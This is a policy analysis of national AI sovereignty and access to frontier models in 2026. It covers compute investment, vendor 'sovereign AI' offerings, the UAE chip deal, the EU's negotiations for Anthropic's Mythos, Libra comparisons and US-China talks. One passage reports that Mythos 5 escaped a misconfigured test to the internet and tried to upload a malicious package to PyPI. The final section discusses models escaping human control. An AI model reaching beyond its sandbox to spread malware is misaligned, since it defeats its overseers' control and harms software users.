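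Britain increased its public AI computing about tenfold within a year of January 2025, mainly through the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI uses about 5 megawatts, while a leading company's training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much. The government also launched a £500 million fund for British AI companies in April 2026 and added £60 million in October. UKAI complained that these efforts were too fragmented and asked for a single plan. Woodward and Rogoyski see Britain as a well-resourced country that is sensibly buying the ability to run and test models but still cannot buy guaranteed access to American ones.

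### What the Sovereign AI Index measures

CNAS tries to count all such efforts outside the United States and China in its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). To be included, a project must have a formal government commitment, such as a law or contract, and a real contribution of money or resources. It must also aim to strengthen the country's security, economy or culture, and it must build infrastructure, models or data. If the budget is public, governments must contribute at least $2 million to an infrastructure project or $250,000 to a model or data project. These low thresholds let poorer countries qualify. Press releases that only announce a partnership do not count.

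By June 2026 the index had 184 projects. About 59 per cent involved infrastructure, 32 per cent models and 9 per cent data. Governments started 41 of them in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). However, 40 per cent of the countries had only one project. India had the most, with 11, but the number of projects is a poor guide to their scale. The ten largest spenders accounted for about 90 per cent of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone accounted for almost two-thirds.

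CNAS warns that its investment totals combine early announcements, signed contracts and money already spent, so they reflect governments' ambitions better than what governments have built. A government that meets the criteria may still cancel its project later.

More than three-fifths of the projects in the index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, so American companies take part in about half of all the projects. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Almost no projects used Chinese models before 2025, but projects in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and Kazakhstan, now do.

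Countries show some signs of growing independence. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026. But CNAS counts chip suppliers as partners, and it cannot envision a computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology in the near term, so some of these projects have probably not disclosed whose chips they use. The growth in national models trained from scratch is better evidence. Their number more than doubled between the end of 2024 and June 2026, to 21.

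All of these models are well behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Some are still useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. The adapted model did this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

### Sovereignty as a product

Some of the strongest calls for national AI come from companies that sell the equipment to build it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Paris audience in November 2023 that "every region and every country" needed to build sovereign AI. Sales to such projects reportedly bring Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue.

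*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford study by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI sell as sovereign AI. It found Nvidia "AI factories", which are ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries, and 18 national partnerships with OpenAI. These numbers do not measure the whole market, because the study relied mainly on official announcements and counted only offers that the companies had explicitly presented as sovereign or had sold under particular programme names.

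The companies offer different degrees of control. Microsoft lets some customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so it cannot read their data. Two French companies, S3NS and Bleu, run clouds that use Google's and Microsoft's technology respectively, to keep the data under French and European law. Defence agencies can buy systems with no connection to the provider's wider network. Microsoft and AWS have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues take that promise as an implicit admission that American law still applies to them.

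They also conclude that these products can deepen a country's dependence. A country that builds everything on Nvidia's technology would have to rewrite much of its code to change suppliers. OpenAI's partners can adapt its models to local needs but cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. Projects can also be delayed or shelved before the infrastructure is in place. US export controls on Nvidia's chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and OpenAI shelved a planned British data-centre project in 2026 without any government order.

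Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS have funded the Stanford institute that published the study. This makes the study's criticism of them more credible, though a sceptic might see their influence in its advice that governments should accept some dependence on American suppliers. However, that advice fits the findings of CNAS, which used different methods.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies are redefining sovereignty as something they can sell. It compares Nvidia with the foreign oil companies of the twentieth century. When Aramco was American-owned, it described its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership that would modernise the nation. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company used complicated royalty formulas to bargain over payments without giving up control of the oil. When oil-producing countries later gained formal ownership,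 many still lacked the expertise to check what the foreign companies were doing.

Training was part of the problem, because the oil companies taught local workers to operate foreign machinery while most engineering and research stayed abroad. Yew and colleagues would therefore judge a sovereign AI project by whether its staff learn skills that work with any supplier's technology. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, which could help the country or simply create more customers for Nvidia. Its NeMo software for building models is open source, but using it in a finished product requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, licences for a national data centre with 10,000 chips would cost $45 million a year.

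Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Oil companies went to countries that already had oil, whereas AI companies are selling a technology that most of their customers lack. A government can refuse to buy it, or buy it from several companies, while an oil-rich country could not move its oil.

### What partial control is worth

Partial control still has value. Meinhardt and colleagues found that most of the programmes help keep citizens' data and government records in the country, and that many give local developers their first real access to advanced chips. The Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments, warns in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* that leaders' instinctive response is often "to try to do everything at home". A government that gave up that ambition could still try to control the parts whose loss would hurt it most.

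Partial control also gives a country more time to respond. In June 2026 foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's best models within hours. If the United States instead banned chip exports to a country that ran an open-weight model in its own data centre, the chips already there would keep working. The country would lose access to repairs, software updates and replacements, and its AI would slowly fall behind, but it would have months or years to find another supplier or negotiate.

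A local data centre does not give this protection if it runs a closed foreign model, because the developer could still have to withdraw the model. The protection also depends on the chips' maker having no control over them after delivery. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced chips to have location verification. This would give Washington some continuing oversight of chips it can now lose track of after installation, though it would not let anyone switch them off.

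## The view that governments will bargain for access

A government that cannot build frontier AI, and would lose too much by banning it, can offer the supplier something in return for access. On this view, most governments will do so because they need the service more than they fear the company or country behind it. In late May 2026, for example, the European Commission sent officials to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. Within a week, the Commission also proposed a law that would keep American cloud companies out of Europe's most sensitive public contracts.

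The Commission had good reason to ask for access. Mythos found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws in its first month of restricted use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. Some were in software that European banks and governments used, but no EU institution could see the findings. Banning Mythos would have left the flaws in place, and Europe had no equivalent. Even after the US order of June 2026 cut off foreign users, the Commission said only that such measures should not discriminate against partners, The News International's *EU commission reviews practical impact of Anthropic decision* (2026) reported. The Commission kept negotiating.

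### What each side can offer

Governments that depend on foreign AI companies can offer more than money in exchange for access. The Gulf states have energy, land and capital, and Kenya offers geothermal power to foreign companies that build data centres there. A government can also promise to keep Chinese technology out of its networks, which matters more to the US government than to the firms. The Netherlands and Taiwan host ASML and TSMC, which American AI companies cannot do without. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to use such strengths in negotiations, though a country that withheld its best company's products would hurt that company too.

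Regulation can help or hurt a government's bargaining position. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model for evaluation, fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or have the model withdrawn from the EU market. But according to *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the leading developers have preferred testing by Britain's AI Security Institute because it has no regulatory power. The institute offers them expert testing without the risk of a fine, and Britain tested Mythos months before the EU did.

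In return, dependent governments want models, chips and early warning of software flaws. They often have to bargain with both the firm and its home government, because either can block access that the other would grant.

### What makes a promise of access credible

A home government has a reason to break a promise of access when

B > L + R + T

B is the security benefit the supplying government expects from cutting off supply, L is the sales its firms would lose, R is the harm from retaliation, and T is the trust it would lose with other customers. A dependent government tries to make the right-hand side larger. In June 2026 American officials thought B was large and urgent, while most of the immediate cost fell on Anthropic, which had no say in the decision. A contract with the company is therefore a weak guarantee.

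In 1983, the economist Oliver Williamson compared credible commitments to an exchange of hostages, in which each side holds something that the other would lose by breaking the deal. Chips that an American company has installed abroad are such a hostage, because the host government could seize them, and foreign investments in the United States give Washington a hostage in return.

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments negotiate standing assurances like those they use for energy and defence supplies. The home government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies in advance, exempt them where possible and offer a remedy if it broke these commitments. These assurances would not make a cutoff impossible, but they would raise T, because other customers could see that the government had broken a specific promise.

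### The United Arab Emirates trades alignment for chips

The United Arab Emirates started making concessions well before it had an agreement. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, had used Chinese equipment and invested in Chinese firms, which worried American officials. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because "we cannot work with both sides". Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under a binding agreement that gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances.

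In March 2025 the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. On 15 May, while President Trump was visiting Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced an "AI Acceleration Partnership" and a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The White House said that the UAE would align its national security rules with American ones and prevent restricted technology from reaching other countries. The UAE would also build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. American companies would operate the data centres in Abu Dhabi and sell cloud services from them.

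Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank announced on 22 May that the first part of the campus would be a one-gigawatt project called Stargate UAE. They planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026.

Washington kept its leverage by approving the chips in instalments. Bloomberg reported the first licences, for American companies operating in the UAE, in October 2025. On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised G42 itself to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips if it met security and reporting requirements. By Woodward and Rogoyski's power estimates, that many chips would need 45 to 63 megawatts, about 1 per cent of the planned campus's power capacity. The UAE would need many more approvals to fill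 the campus, and the Commerce Department could withhold them if it became dissatisfied.

Other countries may find this deal hard to copy. Few have as much spare capital and energy as the UAE, which also had financial ties to the president's family. Two weeks before the announcement, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund agreed to use the Trump family company's stablecoin for a $2 billion investment. The New York Times found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other, and the White House denied any connection.

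The published terms of the UAE's agreement covered chips, investment and security but did not guarantee access to particular models. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models in June 2026, it made no exception for Emiratis. The UAE had secured higher priority for hardware, and the chips already in Abu Dhabi kept working.

### The European Union's route to Mythos

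The EU began asking for access to Mythos in April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model and limited it to a group of vetted organisations called Project Glasswing. Anthropic justified the limit by citing how much damage the model could do if misused. Price was unlikely to be the obstacle for the EU, since Anthropic charged the group $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

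Pressure on Anthropic grew in May, when euro-area finance ministers asked for access and the European Central Bank convened banks to discuss the risks. Anthropic declined an invitation to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because it came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission access to its new model, in a letter from George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led its talks with Brussels. The French bank BNP Paribas was also expanding its work with Mistral, a French AI developer, to prepare for more powerful hacking models.

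Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos over the weekend after the San Francisco meeting, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. The two sides still had to agree on terms. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reported that one question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European officials used the model. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explained that the EU also had to put security safeguards in place before it could use Mythos.

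The US order of 12 June then interrupted the talks. When the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on 30 June, Mythos 5 at first remained available only to approved American organisations. Bertuzzi wrote on 7 July that ENISA had gained restricted access, but the Commission confirmed only on 10 September that the agency had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defence. By then, Project Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations, including NATO.

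The EU received Mythos 5 after Anthropic had already replaced it with Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September with better cybersecurity abilities. ENISA did not get the newer model. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Anthropic had also just disclosed a badly configured test in which Mythos 5 reached the internet and tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Incidents like this give a developer good reason to be careful about who uses such a model, even if the delay also suits its commercial interests.

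Why Anthropic gave ENISA access is unclear. BDM presents the access as an application of the EU's AI Act, but the Act lets the Commission demand a model to check whether its developer follows the rules, not to help Europe defend its networks. Anthropic also made its offer two months before that power took effect. The Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement", and ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Competition from OpenAI probably helped, because withholding Mythos would no longer have left European defenders without a frontier model.

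The European Commission now wants a regular procedure for such requests. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, promises a "blueprint" by the end of the year that would set criteria for which European organisations should get access and how they should keep the model secure. The blueprint should also include a plan for what the EU would do if a company or foreign government withdrew access. The Commission will consider buying access jointly with member states, which could get better terms than 27 governments negotiating separately. But the plan has no legal force, as The Record points out, so developers could ignore the blueprint.

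### Open-weight models as a fallback

Roger Fisher and William Ury argued in *Getting to Yes* (1981) that a negotiator's strength depends on what happens if the talks fail. A government with no alternative has to accept almost any terms, but one that can run a good open-weight model on its own machines can reject a bad offer. It would lose only the difference between that model and the best closed one.

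That difference depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski think that, since Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, governments may be able to fall back on a capable general-purpose model, although the difference still matters in cybersecurity.

Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months covers only cybersecurity. A government that wants AI for translation or office work can therefore bargain from a much stronger position than one that wants to protect its power grid.

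British and American evaluators found a similar weakness when they tested Kimi K3 in July. They gave it 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code on the target's computer. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller difference, but ENISA was asking for something closer to the unrestricted version.

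People disagree about how dependable open models are as a fallback. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, argued that they attract customers because "no country can suddenly announce a ban on its use". Woodward and Rogoyski are less confident, because in July Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. An association of American start-ups wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and companies to oppose restrictions on publishing such models. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

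Lewis is right about copies that a government already holds and can run itself. But the largest models need so many chips that most users will run them through a cloud provider. If that provider is American, Washington could order it to stop hosting them.

### Whether firms have the upper hand

Some people think governments should bargain with technology companies rather than with Washington. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest of these companies exercise a form of sovereignty over the digital world. For example, after a crowd attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended the sitting president's accounts, though no court or law required them to. In Bremmer's view, governments have to treat such companies as powers in their own right.

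His argument fits Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, better than almost any other case. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded, Ukraine's digital minister publicly asked Musk for Starlink. Musk turned it on within hours, and the first terminals arrived on 28 February. The Ukrainian army came to rely on it for communications and flying drones.

That September, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, so it could attack the Russian fleet with drone boats. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered a cut in service in parts of Ukraine that month, while Ukrainian troops were trying to retake territory. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. But by Musk's own account of Sevastopol, a private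 citizen had decided where an army at war could use its main communications system.

The usual reply is that a home government can overrule a firm whenever it cares enough. SpaceX needs American licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies, and the Pentagon is one of its largest customers. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, SpaceX later sold the US military a version of Starlink that let the government decide how people could use it in Ukraine. The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it was paying for Starlink there. In frontier AI, the Commerce Department got its way within 90 minutes in June 2026, despite Anthropic's objections.

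This is a good answer to the claim that firms outrank their own governments, but it offers little reassurance to Ukraine, which faced risks from both SpaceX and the American government. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Kyiv for a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. Ukraine still had to bargain with SpaceX directly, and in February 2026 it persuaded the company to block Russian forces from using smuggled terminals.

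Bremmer's argument also fits the spring of 2026 well. From April until the end of May, Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos, and finance ministers had to lobby a private company to learn about security flaws in their own banks' software. Firms have a great deal of power over foreign governments until their home government intervenes. After that, they can keep their promises only as far as the home government allows.

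### The layered strategy and a second cutoff

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments not to rely on any single protection. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access, buying enough domestic computing power to run models, and keeping copies of open-weight models. They also recommend sharing facilities with neighbouring countries, training specialists and fixing basic security weaknesses. They want important organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and regularly practise switching to an open-weight model. On 5 June 2026, the US government similarly told its national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control of their systems.

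Suppose the events of June 2026 happened again, and one American company's best models became unavailable for 18 days. A ministry with a contract for a rival's model could move its work within hours if it had practised the switch. In June, OpenAI's existing models were still available, although the company limited the launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later. The strategy works well in this case, but it requires a second contract and some staff time.

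A longer and wider ban would be harder to withstand. If the United States barred foreigners from all its leading closed models for a year, a government with two American suppliers would lose access to both at once. Many allied governments would not trust a Chinese company's service for official work, so they would have to run open-weight models on their own machines. Those models would be six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity but probably closer to it in general work. Ministries that had prepared could tolerate this, but most businesses would not have prepared, and they would all be trying to rent the same limited supply of chips at once.

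In the worst case, China would also stop publishing its models. The fallback would then stop improving, and the gap would grow by a month every month, reaching 18 to 19 months in cybersecurity after a year. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that the best public model completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one of 18 months earlier. A country in this position could be defending itself with a model that much weaker than its attackers'.

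Basic security would then matter more than any model. Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on measures such as patching software and replacing default passwords "almost certainly buys more protection today" than one spent training a model. That advice holds in all three scenarios, and a government can follow it without anyone else's permission.

Guarantees of access are the least tested part of the strategy, since the allies had none in June. A promise of 30 days' notice would have given customers time to move their work. But any home government would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and American officials believed they were facing one. A notice clause would therefore help most in disputes that build slowly, such as those over trade, and least when a government thinks it has found a dangerous model.

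## How far the comparison with Libra holds

Libra's fate suggests that governments can stop a private project if enough of them object early. But when a US order took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, other governments asked for the service back, almost the opposite of their response to Libra in 2019. Frontier AI differs from Libra in who already uses it, who profits from it and how many states produce it.

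| Feature | Libra | Frontier AI in 2026 | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users when governments acted | None | More than a billion for AI as a whole | Bargaining for access |
| Outside partners | Payment firms and a bank, all under financial supervision | Chip makers and cloud companies, some of which own shares in the developers | Control by the home government |
| Home government's interest | Little to gain | Economic growth, military and intelligence use | Control by the home government, perhaps with small ownership stakes |
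| Substitutes | Cash, cards and bank transfers | Many for routine work, few for the hardest tasks | Bargaining for access |
| Ease of copying | Easy to copy the code, but not the reserve or the users | Easy for open-weight models, hard for closed ones | Building AI at home |
| Rivalry between producer states | Weak | Strong, between the United States and China | Control by the home government, and bans on the rival's models |

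### Users, partners and the home government

Governments could block Libra easily because nobody yet held any, whereas a government that shut off AI would have to answer to its own voters and employers, who already use it. But each new model also starts with no users, so governments get a similar chance to block it at release, as happened with GPT-5.6. Only the developer's home government can use that chance to stop a model everywhere.

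Libra also needed partners that regulators could frighten, such as Visa. In February 2026, Pete Hegseth used similar pressure to try to turn military contractors against Anthropic. But Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, so they had much more to lose by abandoning it than Visa did by leaving Libra. The Commerce Department succeeded in June by writing directly to the developer.

The US government had little to gain from Libra in 2019. It now has much to gain from AI. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A government that thinks this way may hold back a particular model but will want the industry to grow. The government's interest can also change, as it did with dollar stablecoins.

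### Substitutes, copies and rivals

Most people in rich countries could do without Libra because their bank transfers and cards already worked well. Many AI products also have good substitutes, which is why Malaysia could block the chatbot Grok with little disruption, but the best models for finding software flaws do not. Governments can therefore ban some AI services while they bargain for access to others.

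Libra and open-weight AI models also differ in what a copy gives its user. Facebook published Libra's code from the start, and former members of the project later used its programming language, Move, to build two new networks, Aptos and Sui. Neither worried finance ministers much, because the code came without Facebook's two billion users. With an open-weight model, the published file is most of what a user needs. This helps governments that want to run AI at home, but it makes bans and control by the developer's home government less effective.

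Rivalry between states barely affected Libra, since David Marcus's warning about foreign digital currencies did not persuade the officials who stopped it. In AI, by contrast, the two producer states, the US and China, are restricting each other. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, while two US House committees are investigating the risks of Chinese models. He doubts that Washington could organise a worldwide boycott of Chinese AI, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment, because other countries have now seen American models become unavailable overnight.

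Countries that one producer excludes can also turn to the other, whereas Libra's backers had no second superpower to turn to in 2019. In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026).

### Why blocking Libra was easy and restraint on AI is hard

A simple model helps to explain why governments agreed so readily about Libra. Two governments each decide whether to allow a system or hold it back. A government that allows it gains a benefit g but suffers harm c at home, and the system also does harm s to the other government. A government that holds it back gains nothing, and still suffers s if the other one goes ahead. If both allow the system, each ends up with

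g − c − s

The numbers in the table below are invented. For Libra, g is 1, c is 2 and s is 1, because a government would have gained little and lost some control over money. For AI, g is 3, c is 2 and s is 2, because the country that goes ahead gains wealth and military strength, while accidents and attacks can harm both countries. The table lists government A's result first and government B's second.

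| Illustration only | Libra | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A allows, B holds back | −1, −1 | +1, −2 |
| A holds back, B allows | −1, −1 | −2, +1 |
| Both allow | −2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Each government does better by blocking Libra, whatever the other does. France and the United States did not need to trust each other, because neither had a reason to cheat. With AI, each government does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, so both end up at −1 when both could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which arises whenever g is larger than c but smaller than c + s.

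The numbers for AI apply to the producer states. A government with no leading developer gives up much less by supporting limits, though its people would have to wait longer for better models. The governments that would lose least from limits therefore have the least AI development to limit. The June order does not contradict this, because the Commerce Department meant to let Americans keep using the models and left foreigners to bear much of the loss.

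Real governments also deal with each other repeatedly, and a country that breaks an agreement this year can expect its rival to do the same next year. The threat of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if each side can tell when the other has cheated. Nobody could have launched Libra secretly, since it needed millions of public users. But a company can train an AI model in its own data centre, and foreign governments may learn of it months later or not at all.

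### June 2026: the allies ask for access

European officials reacted to the order with alarm, Euronews' *'Wake-up call'* (2026) reported the next day. They most often named Mistral as an alternative, but critics elsewhere in the EU thought one French firm was not enough to base a whole continent's plans on, according to Stanciuc's *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (2026).

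Three days after the order, the G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. According to the G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto, the heads of AI companies joined them for the first time in a working session, which covered access to frontier models and cooperation against cyber threats. The leaders had recently been shocked twice, first when Mythos revealed how weak their computer defences were, and then when the US government showed that it could withhold the tool.

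President Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models but called the order "strictly nationalist", Newsday reported. He urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the lunch that sharing the best models was in the "mutual interest" of both sides, according to The National (2026). Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, wanted the technology to be available to all countries.

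Allied officials discussed the "trusted partners" plan mainly with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who had signed the order. They had not settled whether the partners would be countries or companies. A White House official said only that the administration had "an open line of communication with our allies", according to Arab News.

In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing AI's opportunities and risks, and a group of cyber experts to share more information. They did not mention access to models. Their call on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions" was in a passage about energy.

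The G7 was much firmer about stablecoins in October 2019, when the United States and its allies were worried about the same company, Facebook. At Evian, the allies' main complaint was about the United States, and they could do little more than ask it to reconsider. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that the trusted-partners plan would rank allies by how far Washington trusts them, much as US rules on advanced chips do.

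The leaders agreed that AI is dangerous. At the summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum to set testing standards, and the head of the Canadian developer Cohere thought there was a consensus that "we need something". But Macron wanted democracies to cooperate partly to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian governments. That gives allies a reason to act with the United States against China, whereas limits on the technology itself would need China's agreement.

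### The United States and China talk

American and Chinese officials had held only one formal meeting on AI before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese criticised American restrictions on their industry. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* suggests that fear of Mythos brought the subject back in spring 2026. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to improve communication about AI risks.

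Progress since then has been slow. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that one consultant expected the first talks to cover basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that when Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

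On the morning of that summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice), according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Later that day, Xi said that the development of AI must always remain under human control, which seems to conflict with Trump's account of China's position.

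Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they both favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He also rejected global regulation of AI that day. The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi asked for more coordination on AI risks but mentions no agreement on guardrails.

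The G7 working group had set out what an issuer must do before launch within four months of Facebook announcing Libra, whereas seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the two governments that matter most had only a channel for reporting incidents and an undefined phrase. The channel could still be useful, since a government that learns quickly about an accident abroad has more time to protect itself.

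### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has made the most ambitious attempt to bring the two producers into a wider agreement. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham, the prime minister, offered in September 2026 to act as an honest broker. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree on one core principle, that humans always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact".

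The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

None of these guardrails requires a developer to wait for approval before releasing a model. The G7 and the EU made that demand of stablecoins in 2019. The Compact also does not promise any country access to frontier AI, which most of the allies wanted at Evian. Britain may have left out both demands to give Trump and Xi fewer reasons to refuse.

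According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises a Politico article, Burnham's model is the G20 of 2009, when Gordon Brown persuaded the large economies to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Brown's London summit set up the Financial Stability Board, one of the bodies that examined Libra ten years later. Governments could respond to Libra within weeks partly because they already had institutions, staff and habits of cooperation from the 2008 crisis. AI has no institution with comparable reach, and Burnham is asking governments to build one before a disaster.

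Politico expected trouble from American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and warnings from the technology companies. Burnham has admitted that it will be hard to design controls that both Washington and Beijing accept, according to Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), which cites The Economist. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain plans to seek this agreement before it passes its own AI law. The United States and China, the two governments least likely to hurry, could therefore delay Britain's domestic rules.

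### The case that fear could unite governments

Fear of losing control of AI could still change the producers' calculations. In the illustration above, it would raise c, the harm that a government expects at home from its own companies' systems. If c rises from 2 to 4, a government that goes ahead alone gets 3 − 4 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets by holding back. Going ahead is also the worse choice if its rival goes ahead. Holding back would then be better for each producer whatever the other did, as blocking Libra was for governments, and neither producer would need to trust the other.

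Some well-placed people already expect a large c. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 29 November the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. In September a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill everyone in the next decade at 10 per cent. That month Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were slowing down. But the rivalry remained, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead.

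China's warnings have also become stronger. Besides Xi's remarks in Shenzhen, a November essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Party officials read Qiushi, so it is harder to dismiss the essay as a message for foreigners. Chinese officials had raised similar fears before. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that worries about AI causing human extinction, quotes an earlier official call to make sure that people can "press the stop button at critical moments".

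A sceptic would reply that the country that is behind gives up less by accepting restraint, and that China would gain from rules that slowed American companies. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers similarly think the United States proposes guardrails when its lead is small and prefers pressure when its lead is large. Fear also does not make it easier to check whether countries keep their promises. Chinese experts worry that foreign inspectors would use access to a model's training data and code to spy, but promises are hard to trust without inspections. These experts also doubt that an American promise would survive the next change of government.

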